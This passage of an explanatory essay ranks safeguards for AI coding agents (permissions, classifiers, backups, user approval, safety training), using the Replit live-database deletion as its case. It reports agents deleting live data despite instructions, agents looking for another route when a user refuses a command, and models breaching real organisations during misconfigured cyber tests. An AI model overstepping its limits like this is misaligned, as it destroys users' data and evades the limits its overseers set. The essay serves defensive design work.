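Masad announced the separation within days, saying it would prevent such a deletion "categorically". Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the separation began as a beta version. Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. The saved versions include the contents of the development database.

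An agent's mistake can still reach live data when the user publishes the app. If the agent has removed a column from the development database, publishing removes it from the live database too. Before applying changes that could destroy data, Replit flags them, lets the user test the app on a copy, and waits for approval. A user who overlooks a question about a renamed column can still lose everything in it. Protection therefore depends on the user reading a warning, though only when publishing and with time to think.

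Planning mode, which Real Python lists among the agent's current features, does not fully replace a freeze. Lemkin doubted that it would enforce one, and it does not protect users who forget to select it.

### Ranking instructions, permissions and approval

Lemkin's instruction in capital letters worked only if the agent followed it, just as a warning sign works only if a worker obeys it. The test used so far is based on what a person must do once the danger is present. Taken literally, it would make the instruction a technical measure, because no person had to do anything after Lemkin typed it. For agents, the test should therefore also require that a technical measure work even when the model it is meant to restrain makes the wrong choice.

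| Measure against deletion of live data | What must go right when the agent attempts it | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works only with invented data | Nothing, because no live data are within reach | Inherently safe design |
| Agent has read-only access to live data | The database rejects the command | Safeguard |
| Separate program screens each command | The program recognises the danger | Safeguard, often with a learned component |
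| Backup that the agent cannot delete | Somebody restores it afterwards | Safeguard that limits the harm |
| User approves each command | The user understands it and refuses | Organisational |
| Written instruction | The agent's model follows it | Equivalent to an instruction to a worker |

Restoring from an hourly backup loses half an hour of work on average. A backup can't undo an email the agent has sent or a customer list it has published, so for those actions the agent's permissions matter more.

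Suppose that, without protection, agents would wrongly try to delete live data in 100 of 100,000 sessions. If a written instruction prevents 95% of these attempts, five databases are lost. If instead the agents have read-only access, and an administrator has set the permission wrongly in 1 case in 500, the expected loss is 0.2 databases. With both measures, the expected loss is 0.01 databases if the failures are independent. The instruction is worth keeping, but the permission reduces the expected loss by a larger factor.

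### How approval holds up

Many coding agents ask the user before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if that share were harmless.

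A better test includes commands already known to be dangerous. Hyrax reports that in Anthropic's test, people stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. The share they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did not get worse as the session went on.

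The classifier missed 11% of the commands and the people missed 86%. Having people approve commands after the classifier would help little. If the two missed commands independently, the share getting through would fall only from 11% to 9.5%.

These results call for some caution because Anthropic conducted the comparison itself, sells the agent, and benefits when it works for longer without interruption. People testing software may also be less careful than people whose own files are at stake. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline within a session fits other evidence.

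*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code changes in their ordinary work. Between their least and most experienced stages, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The changes had not become smaller, and the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. This pattern is consistent with habituation, but reviewers might instead have learned which kinds of change they could safely trust, and the study does not establish that they let more faults through.

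Even a reviewer who is not tired needs enough information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the request did not explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. The reports come only from people who had something go wrong, so they do not show how often agents damage files.

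A combination of steps may also be dangerous, even if each request could look reasonable by itself. For example, an agent might copy a customer list into a folder for a report and later publish that folder. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a greater problem than it was for older permission screens, because the action itself may not contain the information a user needs.

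*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that when a user refuses a request, agents look for another way to complete the task. One software practitioner refused several requests and then could not tell whether the agent's new approach still respected the limit. Removing a permission blocks every command that needs it, not just the one a user refuses.

**Asking less often.** Hyrax also reports that users reject an agent's overall plans 39% of the time, far more often than they reject single commands. People seem to review better when they see a whole decision. If an agent makes 200 requests a day and the user spends ten seconds on each, the user spends 33 minutes reviewing and gives little thought to any request. If permissions and backups make all but two of the actions harmless, the user can spend ten minutes on each of those two and still save time.

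Users can also set rules in advance for whole categories of action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests such rules, which can return doubtful cases to the user. It cites Michael and Roesner's analysis of 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents, which found that a permission given in advance may not fit a later situation. For example, permission to delete temporary files becomes unsafe if someone stores the only copy of a report among them.

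Employers can try to keep reviewers alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from it. These measures are sensible, but they are organisational and support human review, which is itself an organisational measure, so they suit the few remaining decisions better than hundreds of commands a day.

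### Where safety training belongs

Developers also train models to behave safely. In fine-tuning, they take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and adjust it using examples of good answers or ratings of its output. This training has two plausible places in the hierarchy of controls.

Training a model is arguably inherently safe design because, like limiting a press's force, it changes the product instead of adding a guard. The training applies wherever the model is used, users cannot forget to switch it on, and it protects bystanders as well as users.

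On the other view, training a model resembles training a worker, because it makes compliance more likely but not certain. A model trained not to delete databases can still delete one, whereas a press with too little force to crush a hand cannot crush one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Those attackers were trying to make the models misbehave, but Lemkin was trying to prevent misbehaviour.

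Ziosi and colleagues adapt the three-step hierarchy in ISO and IEC's general safety guide to arrange measures for the most capable AI models.

| Level | Example | Nearest step in the hierarchy | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Leave dangerous material out of the training data | Inherently safe design | Reliable control over which abilities the model lacks |
| Model | Fine-tuning; removing knowledge after training | Technical control | Proof that the effect lasts |
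| System | Monitoring and filters around the model | Safeguard | Filters that keep up with changes in models and use |
| Wider ecosystem | Documentation and incident reports | Information for use | Evidence that the information leads to action |

They themselves compare data filtering to inherently safe design and call the model-level measures engineering controls. The steps given for the last two levels are inferred from their order.

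The main doubt is whether a control's place in the hierarchy predicts how effective it will be. Filtering training data seems able to keep a model ignorant of complex scientific subjects, but it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Methods for removing knowledge after training suppress it in most situations, but determined users can bring it back. An engineer can rank a fixed guard above a warning before seeing either in use, but nobody can yet reliably do the same for AI across the four levels. Filtering also does little to prevent an accident like Lemkin's, because a coding agent has to know how to delete data to do its job.

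*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* sorts the same measures differently. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 measures from 13 documents and grouped them without ranking them. They class training a model to follow human values as technical and access management as an operational process. Their access category concerns who may use an AI system and for what purpose, so it covers procedures such as checking a customer's identity. A database that rejects an agent's command is not a procedure, so the classification does not put training above access limits of that kind.

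The comparison with a worker is also imperfect because a model does not get tired, and developers can test it in the same situation thousands of times. But as with the cameras that stop robots, the results hold only for situations like those in the tests, and every copy of the model shares any weakness the tests miss.

Layer-of-protection analysis can resolve the dispute. Bridges and colleagues do not count an operator as a protective layer if the operator's own mistake started the sequence of events. For the same reason, the model that attempts the deletion should not count as the layer that prevents it. Better training reduces how often dangerous attempts occur, so it belongs in the first figure of the calculation, the number of attempts per year. If training cuts attempts from 100 to 10 a year, a permission that fails 1 time in 500 lets through 0.02 a year instead of 0.2. Training is therefore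 very valuable, but it is neither inherently safe design nor a substitute for the permission. A written instruction belongs in the same figure as training because it relies on the same model to follow it.

### Access limits need upkeep

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that two of its Claude models and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Such a test should confine a model to practice targets, whatever the model attempts, but this technical limit works only if people set it up correctly.

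The failure resembles a broken interlock that nobody has tested, and the same approximation can be used to estimate its effect. If a test environment develops such a fault once every two years on average, it will be faulty about 25% of the time when staff check it once a year and about 0.5% of the time when they check it every week.

In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Both are organisational steps that work completely while they last but offer no protection once testing resumes. A lasting technical step would be an automatic check that prevents a test from starting if its environment can reach anything outside it. Somebody would still have to maintain the check and investigate when it fails.

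Replit's response was mainly technical, but it also needed upkeep. Under an older system, copying an app created a second one connected to the same database, and the published versions of both used that database too. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin lost his data. Its rule about the live database covers only the one that Replit manages. Users who connect an app to an outside database have to check for themselves what the agent can change there.

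Teams also face pressure to loosen access limits, because the limits slow their work. Anthropic describes a sandbox, an isolated space in which an agent can work, as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring. A team in a hurry can avoid this work by granting broad access once and never withdrawing it. This is the drift towards risk that Leveson describes. An administrator can at least detect it by listing everything an agent is allowed to delete and comparing the list with last month's, but cannot list what a tired user will approve.
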